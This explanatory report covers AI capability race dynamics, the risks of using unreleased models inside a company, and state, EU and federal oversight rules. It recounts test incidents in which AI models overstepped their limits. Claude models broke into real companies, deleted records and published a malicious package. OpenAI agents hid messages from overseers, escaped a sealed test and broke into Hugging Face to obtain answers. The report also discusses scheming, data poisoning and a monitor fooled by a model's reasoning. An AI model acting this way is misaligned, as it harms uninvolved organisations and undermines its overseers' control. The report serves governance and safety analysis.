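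General scores can also make the gap in a dangerous ability look longer than it is. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as a US model from December 2025, but as good at hacking as one from February 2026. Defenders who relied on the overall figure would have expected two more months than they had. The hacking results do not show how far behind these models are on biological weapons.

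### How soon others matched Mythos Preview

By one measure, OpenAI caught up with Mythos Preview on April 23, 2026, when it released GPT-5.5, 16 days after Mythos Preview was announced. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, and Mythos Preview 68.6%. AISI also tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder, and GPT-5.5 later also completed it.

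*OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) pointed out that anyone could use GPT-5.5. So for nearly seven of the nine weeks in which Anthropic kept Mythos from the public, OpenAI was offering a broadly comparable model. However, safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5 would have made it less useful to criminals than its test scores suggest.

OpenAI can't have copied Mythos Preview in 16 days, so it must already have been close to matching it. AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, competitors will reach similar abilities at about the same time without aiming for them.

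GPT-5.5 did not fully match Mythos Preview. AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" six times in ten. With so few attempts, the difference between six and three could be luck, but the new version also completed AISI's second simulation, which GPT-5.5 had not. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them on building exploits, and called Mythos Preview a major advance. jc-aiwiki's summary of the results put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval of 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 only two or three months ahead.

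Open-weight models took longer. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, about three months after Anthropic's announcement, but it was much worse at exploits. In August, Z.ai judged its GLM-5.3 so good at hacking that it delayed publishing the weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If Epoch AI's lag of 6 to 7 months is counted from that release, GLM-5.3 roughly matched the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

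### Could small models have found the same flaws?

Stanislav Fort's company, AISLE, uses AI to find and repair software flaws. Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could recover much of the analysis behind Anthropic's best-known examples. All eight models he tried detected a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, and one fully worked out the subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

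However, AISLE had given the models the function that contained the flaw, explained how it fitted into the system, and often added a hint, such as "consider wraparound behavior". Mythos Preview had started from whole codebases. Fort acknowledged this difference, and argued that a well-designed search program would narrow the code down in the same way.

The perfect score on FreeBSD also looks weaker after AISLE tested six of the models on the repaired function, three times each. Only one labelled it safe every time, and three reported a flaw every time. A model that flags all code as dangerous will never miss a flaw, but it is useless for finding one among thousands of functions.

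Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, repeated the experiment without the help. In *Needles and haystacks*, no model found the flaw when it had to examine the whole file, and none found it reliably when given just the function. They did so only when given a precise description of how the flaw worked. Fort's results therefore support the narrower claim that small models can often explain a flaw once something else has located it. That still helps defenders, and attackers who have a good search program.

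### What makes the gap longer or shorter

Computing power limits how fast the leaders advance more than how fast others catch up. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet the two models, released less than six months apart, scored almost the same. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. US export controls on advanced chips make it harder for Chinese companies to train large models and serve many customers, but have not stopped them from following the leaders within months.

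Catching up is cheap partly because developers can imitate competitors' models. In a method called distillation, a developer sends a competitor's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai had made GLM-5.2 partly by distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

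A White House memorandum of April 2026 asserted that distilled copies do not reach the original's full performance, and Kimi K3's poor results on exploits would fit that claim. But dualuse's *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that GLM-5.1, allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, beat Opus 4.6 in a private test of finding and exploiting real flaws.

Competitors cannot distil a model they cannot query, so withholding a model in itself lengthens the time they need to catch up. Publishing the methods shortens that time. Two students rebuilt GPT-2 six months after OpenAI described it. Theft of the weights could reduce the time to however long it takes to copy a file. Even an announcement helps competitors, because they learn from it that an approach works.

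### Why developers release too soon

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a simple model of a race to build powerful AI, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. Each developer has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its system avoids disaster. More safety means slower development, so the developer with the highest *c* − *s* wins. If there is a disaster, everyone gets a payoff of 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and a loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is how much worse it is to lose than to win.

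Suppose there are two developers, and both know that the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, its rival can win only by going below *s* − *d*. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − *d* to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The rival will therefore cut its safety and win unless *s* is at most *d*/*e*. To stay ahead, the leader has to choose *d*/*e*, or full safety if *d* is at least as large as *e*. This gives the following chances of avoiding disaster:

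| Leader's lead (*d*) | Losing is as bad as disaster (*e* = 1) | Losing costs half the prize (*e* = 0.5) | Losing costs a fifth (*e* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

With a lead of 0.1 and *e* at 0.5, the leader can expect 0.2 and its rival 0.1. If both chose full safety, they would get 1 and 0.5, five times as much. But the rival could then break the agreement, cut its safety to just under 0.9, and expect almost 0.9 instead of 0.5. An agreement therefore works only if each side can check what the other is doing and cheating is penalized. The developers could also promise in advance to share the winner's profits, which lowers *e*. In the table's first row, reducing *e* from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 20% to 50%.

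*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that developers may not wait, however large the potential disaster, because the fear of coming second can outweigh the value of waiting. A developer that expects its rival to go ahead will face the danger whether or not it holds back.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in a developer's own interest. It argues that people overrate the prize and that racing makes opponents more likely to race, as Google did after ChatGPT. The model also assumes a single race with a final winner. A company that loses one round can win the next, as the 12 changes of leader show, so losing should do less harm than executives tend to fear. Waiting is therefore less risky for an ordinary product than for a system that its makers expect to settle the race for good.

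### Can a leader afford to wait?

In the model, a developer with a large enough lead can choose full safety and still win. Hinton's defence of Google relies on this point, as does Anthropic's remaining promise to delay a dangerous model.

A leading developer cannot easily tell how long its lead will last because it cannot see its competitors' unreleased models. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected others to need six to twelve months to catch up, but GPT-5.5 was released 16 days later. Google led in chatbots for much longer, but it ended its restraint when it lost that lead.

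A lead over open-weight models is easier to count on, because several groups measure it and most of their estimates fall between four and eight months. That is enough time for work like the nine weeks Anthropic spent improving safeguards, but not enough to patch much open-source software. Most of the flaws Anthropic had reported in it still had no known patch in November.

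## Is a model safe if it stays inside the company?

A developer that withholds a model from the public usually keeps using it internally. When Google did this with LaMDA, it posed little risk to people outside the company, because LaMDA could do little except write text. Newer models can also write and run programs and work for hours without supervision, so they can cause harm even if nobody outside the company has access to them. In 2026, models that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing broke into the computer systems of real organizations.

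### What is different inside

A model used inside a company may have fewer safeguards than one released to the public, according to Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). Researchers sometimes work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply even with dangerous requests. Safeguards often make a model less useful, so staff have a reason to want weaker ones.

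The company also has less to lose from a fault in an internal model, because outsiders may never hear about it. Fear of bad publicity helped keep LaMDA inside Google, but it gives a company much less reason to be careful with a model that only its staff use.

An internal model may also have much wider access to computers than a customer's chatbot, which normally cannot access the machines that run it. The internal model may be allowed to read the company's code, write new code and run it, including the code that trains or monitors the next model.

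Stix and colleagues acknowledged that this was partly speculation, because companies had published very little about what their internal models could reach. OpenAI has since published more about its agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. It reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that these agents are now so good at fixing problems with its research systems that one team has stopped holding help sessions for researchers.

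Few outsiders can observe any of this. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI researchers' spending on agents rose steeply in late July. He guessed that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra, but he could not check this.

### How much research the models already do

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 18, 2026) estimated how often agents complete research tasks from staff without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported.

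The figures cover only work researchers chose to delegate, so they don't mean that agents do 46% of OpenAI's research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) pointed out that researchers may also have become better at choosing suitable tasks. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI criticized the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

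Spending on agents is rising even faster than success rates. In October the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, and top researchers reached $23,000 (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). The median had been just over $600 in mid-August. This fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. OpenAI probably pays much less than list prices for its own models, but it clearly relies on them far more than it did at the start of the year.

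In October, each researcher's agents did an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per day. A researcher who spent two hours a day checking that work would have about 21 minutes for every eight hours of it. Agents can check one another's work, but they may all miss a fault that they share.

### Tests that reached real systems

Developers test a model's hacking ability by asking it to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of data. They switch off the safeguards against hacking to see what the model could do without them. The practice network usually has no connection to the internet.

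In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from such a test, Anthropic searched its own records. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company described three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. It found a fourth in August. All four happened in tests that Anthropic runs before release, so none of the models was public at the time:

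- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems in January, after it had been unable to abort its task.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it before the library removed it about an hour later.
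- **An internal research model** broke into an unrelated company's systems, but stopped when it concluded that they were real.

Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the tests, and neither company noticed for months. The first two affected organizations Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins either.

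Such cases were rare. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system, or about one in 23,500. But a developer that runs so many tests should expect rare failures, and the search missed the January case.

At first Anthropic mostly blamed the faulty setup, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. But in September, after a longer analysis, it concluded that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real, which it called biased reasoning, and had recklessly pursued their task despite the possible harm. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its attack and gave it clearer signs that it was on the real internet. It generally continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. But Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond its task, worked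 with other models or tried to hide what it had done.

Anthropic has since tightened its test environments, its monitoring and its requirements for outside partners, and it began to describe these changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its newer models also behave better. In a simulation based on these cases, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%. The models took such actions only after concluding, correctly, that something about the situation was fake, so these rates may not apply to real systems.

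Sealing the network would have prevented all four cases, but not a fifth. Britain's AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected users, internet access during a hacking test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

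### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's case was more serious, because its models broke out of a test environment that the company had tried to seal. Aaj TV's *OpenAI explains how AI models breached Hugging Face* (2026) noted that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public. The other, which did most of the damage, was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were trying to solve a hacking test. They got onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers, and broke into its systems to get them. They downloaded private code and gained administrator-level control of part of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

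The models escaped through a flaw in another company's software that nobody had known about. But OpenAI had also missed several warnings, which OpenAI listed in a technical report:

- **May.** Agents began to leave messages for one another in a shared software store, and some reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed.
- **June 27.** A security alert led staff to a hacking test, but they decided that it did not have to stop.
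- **July 5.** OpenAI found that agents had taken over the software store and shut it down. It resumed hacking tests two days later.
- **July 8.** Agents got onto the internet again, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face.
- **July 19.** OpenAI detected suspicious activity. Hugging Face had already found and stopped the intrusion on its own systems.

The people in charge of incident response did not realize in early July that the agents were communicating, so a better barrier alone would not have been enough. OpenAI also needed someone to connect the warnings and stop the tests.

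OpenAI shut down the prototype, encrypted it and restricted access. It also promised better isolation, monitoring, alignment training and incident response. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was among those who publicly asked for more information in the first days.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it restricted work on Astra further because of the model's hacking ability, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. But researchers used more computing power on other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Restricting one internal model may therefore make it safer without slowing a company's overall research much.

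Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

### When a flawed model helps to build the next one

Stix and colleagues worry especially about "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. If a company used such a model for AI research, the model could influence its successors. This would take five steps, and there is much better evidence for the early ones than for the last:

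1. **The model learns a bad habit in training.** Researchers have observed this. Anthropic found mild biased reasoning in between 1.7% and 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes, depending on the stage of training. In many of these, the model broke a rule after reasoning that the tests would not check.
2. **The company fails to detect it.** This has happened too. Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of how Mythos 5 would behave. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the record of the attack, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning persuaded it that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.
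3. **The company uses the model to build its successor.** OpenAI and Anthropic already do this, under human direction.
4. **The model passes the habit on.** There is only indirect evidence for this. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged cheating, and it attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs. None of eight ordinary Claude models did so. Flawed training tasks can therefore make a model more dangerous, but in this case people had chosen the tasks on purpose. Nobody has reported a model planting such tasks for its successor.
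5. **The successors hide the habit and resist correction.** This is a projection. In 2024 researchers did build "sleeper agent" models that passed safety tests but misbehaved under certain conditions, as AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) recounts, but again people had done this deliberately.

The full scenario requires a model to keep a hidden goal through months of testing and retraining. The models in the 2026 cases were instead recklessly pursuing the tasks people had given them.

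A model can also harm its successors by accident. An agent that carelessly writes a training task with a loophole could teach the next model to look for loopholes. A lapse may have carried over between models at OpenAI. The prototype was in training during the weeks when agents were leaving one another messages. After OpenAI closed that channel, agents running on the prototype soon found another way to leave messages. This is what we would expect if they had learned the behavior in training, but it doesn't prove that they did.

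Using models for research can also make their successors safer. Anthropic found less biased reasoning in Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos 5, and thinks better training tasks were probably the reason. If agents help find and fix flawed tasks, each model could be more reliable than the last. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how well people can check the agents' work.

### A tool that nobody else has

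A perfectly obedient model could also be dangerous if only a few people controlled it. Stix and colleagues imagine a company whose internal model can do the work of AI researchers. The company uses it to build better models and gets further ahead of its competitors. It then stops selling its best models, because competitors could use them to catch up. Its leaders might eventually hold enough economic and political power to undermine democratic government. Outsiders might know little about how they had gained it.

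Companies have already had models well ahead of anything they sold. In 2025, OpenAI had an unreleased model that performed at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition, and in 2026 Anthropic had Mythos Preview.

Some evidence also suggests that internal models speed up research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that help from AI probably explained most of the speedup. At 1.9 times the old pace, a company would make almost 23 months' progress in a year. It would gain about 11 months on a competitor still working at the old pace, but nothing on one that had sped up as much.

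The Rundown AI noted that METR's study was not a controlled experiment and that Anthropic had redacted much of the most informative evidence. Also, faster progress on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to research with vaguer goals.

The later steps are projections, and recent events are mostly evidence against them. The lead in overall capability has passed from one company to another every few months, and OpenAI released Astra even after rating its hacking ability Critical. Companies also still need revenue from customers to pay for computing power. This could change if a model became more valuable to its maker for doing research than as a product.

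Employees are another obstacle to a secret concentration of power. Google employees warned against releasing Bard, and some told journalists about it. But OpenAI surveyed 101 people about its agents, and the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team for three months' access to frontier agents. A company that needed far fewer people would have fewer who could object to its leaders' plans or warn the public.

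### Thieves and insiders

People can also misuse or steal an internal model. Stix and colleagues discuss these risks only briefly, but they give examples. An employee could use a model that lacks safeguards to commit a crime, or secretly alter the training of future models so that they stay loyal to that employee. A foreign government could steal the weights.

Outsiders have already obtained information about AI companies' models or access to them, though neither is as serious as obtaining the weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The group that used Mythos Preview without permission in 2026 included a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors.

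As far as the public knows, no one has yet stolen the weights of a leading unreleased model, and no employee has sabotaged the training of one. Sabotage might require little tampering. In a 2023 study, researchers manipulated a model's output by adding as few as 100 "poisoned" examples to its training data. An employee who did this to a model used to train others might affect several generations of models before anyone noticed.

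Withholding a model reduces the number of people who can misuse it but makes it more attractive to thieves. Competitors can distil a public model, but they would have to steal an internal one, which may also be more advanced. The research organization RAND has defined five levels of security for AI developers, from the first, which keeps out amateurs, to the fifth, which is meant to stop the world's most capable attackers. Google described its protection of Gemini 2.5 as in line with the second level. AI Frontiers argued that the fifth would be too expensive for any single company, and that developers underinvest in security because it slows them down relative to competitors.

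### Why a model should still start inside

Internal deployment has advantages over immediate release. A company knows who its employees are, can record what they do with a model, and can dismiss or sue them for misusing it. It knows much less about the public, and a banned criminal can open a new account. A few thousand employees are also less likely than millions of customers to include someone who wants to build a weapon.

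A company can also withdraw an internal model at once without disappointing customers. OpenAI did this with its prototype, but it did not detect the suspicious activity until six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended. Being able to switch the model off quickly was therefore of little use to Hugging Face.

Internal use also exposes faults before the public encounters them. Anthropic learned from its own tests how good Mythos Preview was at hacking, which gave the company time to build safeguards. After its models broke into other companies' real systems, Anthropic added tests for biased reasoning and recklessness that it now runs before each release. However, those companies had not agreed to be part of any test.

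These advantages mostly help prevent misuse by people. They help much less with a model that causes harm on its own while doing what its developer asked, because that danger depends more on what the model can access than on how many people use it. An internal agent that can change a company's code may be more dangerous than a chatbot with millions of users that can only write text.

The public version of a model can be safer than the internal one in one respect, because it may have safeguards that the internal one lacks. Anthropic calculated that the classifiers on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three break-ins it studied in depth. A company could leave such safeguards on for much of its internal work and give each agent access only to what its task requires. It has to turn the safeguards off for hacking tests, because they would block the tests, so there it has to seal the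 network properly and have someone watch what the model does.

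## Who outside the company can see or stop internal use?

Three American states have passed laws that require large AI developers to tell the government about dangers from models they use internally. Only California's was in force in December 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027. None of them lets officials stop a company from using a model on the grounds that it is dangerous, or requires the company to tell the public that an unreleased model exists.

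### Why the rules usually start at release

Governments usually regulate a product when it reaches the market. Kwon and Casper explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that this approach assumes companies finish a product before anyone uses it, and that the danger comes from customers' use. Neither assumption is quite true of an AI model, because staff can rely on one for months while the company is still training it.

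Release also makes a model visible to outsiders. Users complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it, whatever its developer publishes. Outsiders get no such evidence about a model that stays inside the company. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US government inspectors work at the plants, and with medicine, where companies must submit detailed trial plans before they test a drug.

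A developer that withholds a model can face less scrutiny than one that sells it. For example, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, would make developers of advanced AI give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. But it prohibits breaking its rules only when a model leaves the developer's custody, and officials can't request material they don't know exists. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could use a very capable model for years without anyone outside noticing, unless an employee spoke up.

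### What the three states require

The state laws share most of their wording. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of their requirements apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They are meant to prevent catastrophes, defined as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. An incident counts only if a model contributed in certain ways, such as by helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

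California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a report on a model's risks when it deploys the model, defined as making it available to a third party. Restricted access counts, so Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview to its security partners was probably a deployment. Use by the company's own staff does not count, and neither does access mainly for testing the model.

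SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of these risks. The state keeps the summaries confidential.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 have similar rules. The table draws on the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and, for the Illinois penalties, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026):

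| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on another schedule the state accepts |
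| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

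All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers write many of their own rules in their frameworks, and the states can fine them for breaking those frameworks. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's registration requirement helps identify whom to ask, but a company does not have to list its internal models when it registers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that the new office may write further reporting rules. New York could therefore ask for more detail without passing another law.

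### What the states may still miss

The laws require developers to review risks before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but do not define that word. It could refer to how many employees use the model, how long they use it or how much the company relies on its work.

Three months is also a long time for a model that keeps changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily in February while connecting it to more tools. By March it may be much more capable, yet the company may have judged each change too small to report. Staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before Anthropic announced it, a period that could fall entirely between two summaries.

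The states receive summaries, not test results, and California and New York have no independent way to check those summaries. Illinois will be the first state to require an outside check. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the developer and show the auditor any material reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer must publish the auditor's report, though it may remove trade secrets and other sensitive information. The auditor will check whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, which is useful but doesn't establish that the developer's models are safe.

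The rules on incidents are narrower than they look. Stealing a model's weights or losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Harm on the catastrophic scale described above also counts. The only other kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

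OpenAI may not have had to report the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to California. Nobody reported an injury or anything like $1 billion in damage, so the duty probably applied only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company in this sense, which a lawyer could argue either way. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own models' break-ins, so it probably had no duty to report them to the state. Both companies disclosed what had happened, but another company might not.

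California's legislators had considered a stricter law. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed the definitions of some kinds of incident to cover only those that cause actual harm, and dropped the requirement that companies publish assessments of internal models. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the law treats as large.

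Employees can fill some of these gaps. California and Illinois protect staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger. Large developers must also give these staff a way to report anonymously inside the company. However, California's legislators removed contractors from these protections, and Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protections in New York's law.

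### Two readings of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act does not clearly state whether it covers internal use. Pistillo (2026) calls this an open question and sets out arguments on both sides in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*.

On the broad reading, the Act usually covers internal use. It applies to companies that put an AI system "into service" in the EU, which includes supplying it "for own use". A developer that gives staff in its Dublin office an internal coding agent seems to be doing this. The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply when a company places a model on the market. Under recital 97, an explanatory note in the Act, this includes building the company's own model into a system and putting that system into service. Pistillo adds that the European Commission's guidelines give using a model for "internal processes" as an example of placing it on the market.

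The narrow reading relies on the Act's exceptions. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company builds and uses only for scientific research and development. Recital 97 also exempts a company's own model from the rules for models if its use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that a model that only helps its researchers falls under all of these exceptions.

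The broad reading seems stronger for a model that does a company's everyday work. Kwon and Casper argue that the exception for science is meant for systems such as those built to study AI safety, and that using a model to speed up commercial development should not qualify. A model that writes much of the code for the next commercial product is also arguably essential to that product. But these limits are untested, and it is unclear how far the Act applies to a model that only staff in California use.

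If the Act applies, developers of the most capable models can comply by following its Code of Practice. Developers that sign the code agree to assess risks throughout a model's life and to continue developing or using the model only if the risks are acceptable. This commitment comes closer to a power to stop internal use than anything in the state laws, but the developer defines which risks are acceptable.

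Developers that sign the code must send the EU's AI Office a general description of their safety procedures and a detailed report on each model they place on the market. They must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, even if the model is never released. These incidents include serious cybersecurity breaches, whether or not anyone is hurt. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

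### A model used for three months and never released

Suppose a large developer has offices in San Francisco, New York, Chicago and Dublin. On January 1, 2027, it gives staff in all four offices a new model to use for research on its next commercial model. It retires the new model on March 31 and never releases it, and nothing goes wrong.

- **California.** The company must follow its published framework when it decides to use the model extensively. It owes the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use, but the summary may not arrive until the company is about to retire the model. It need not publish a report on the model.
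- **New York.** The company must register before its New York staff use the model, and send the state a similar summary. If nobody had developed or used the model in New York, the law would not apply to it.
- **Illinois.** The company must register and send a summary here too, but Illinois will not require a framework or an audit until 2028. If the same thing happened that year, an auditor could check whether the company had followed its own rules, perhaps months after it had retired the model.
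- **European Union.** On the broad reading, the company must assess the model's risks and judge them acceptable before using it. If the model counts as placed on the market, the AI Office should also get a detailed report, though Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly the general description of safety procedures for internal models. On the narrow reading, the company owes the EU nothing.

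The company could comply with all four sets of rules without the public ever learning that the model existed.

### The White House accord

The US government has so far relied mostly on voluntary agreements. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. On September 29, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.

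Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027. The White House announced both deadlines in December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). If the standards cover internal use, the auditors could start checking it about a year before Illinois requires an audit. But the commitments are voluntary, and a company would not be fined for breaking them.

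The government can be much more forceful. Its June order to keep foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it stopped some internal use, but only after the company had released the models.

### Approval before release or evaluators inside?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The other two are stricter but would intervene at different points.

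Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This could protect the public well. For instance, officials could have examined Fable 5's safeguards before its release rather than restricting the model three days afterward. But the requirement wouldn't apply to models that developers use only internally. Slow or uncertain approval would give companies another reason to keep their best models internal and use them for research.

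The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could examine models whether or not the company planned to sell them. Evaluators at OpenAI might have noticed that its agents were leaving messages for one another weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The draft would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended, as in that break-in.

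Evaluators inside a company would see some of its most valuable secrets, and might become less critical of people they worked with every day. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, a long time when the lead in AI changes every few months. Still, the draft is the only one of the three that clearly addresses withheld models.

### What developers could disclose

Researchers have proposed more specific reports than the state laws require. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, focus on models that help build or run a developer's AI systems, whether or not the public can use them too. This seems sensible, since a public model can become more dangerous when staff give it access to the company's training code. They recommend disclosures such as these:

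| Subject | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model is related to public ones, how well it does AI research, and what share of the company's internal computing for running models it uses |
| Usage | What tasks it does, how long it works without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
| Safeguards | How the company monitors the model, whether the model can fool the monitors, and how it does on tests for misaligned behavior |
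| Governance | What staff may not use it for, roughly how many people have access, and what the company will do if the model behaves worryingly |

The questions about usage may be the most revealing, because benchmark scores would not show how differently two companies use equally capable models. One might let its model change training code for days without review, while the other has an expert check every change.

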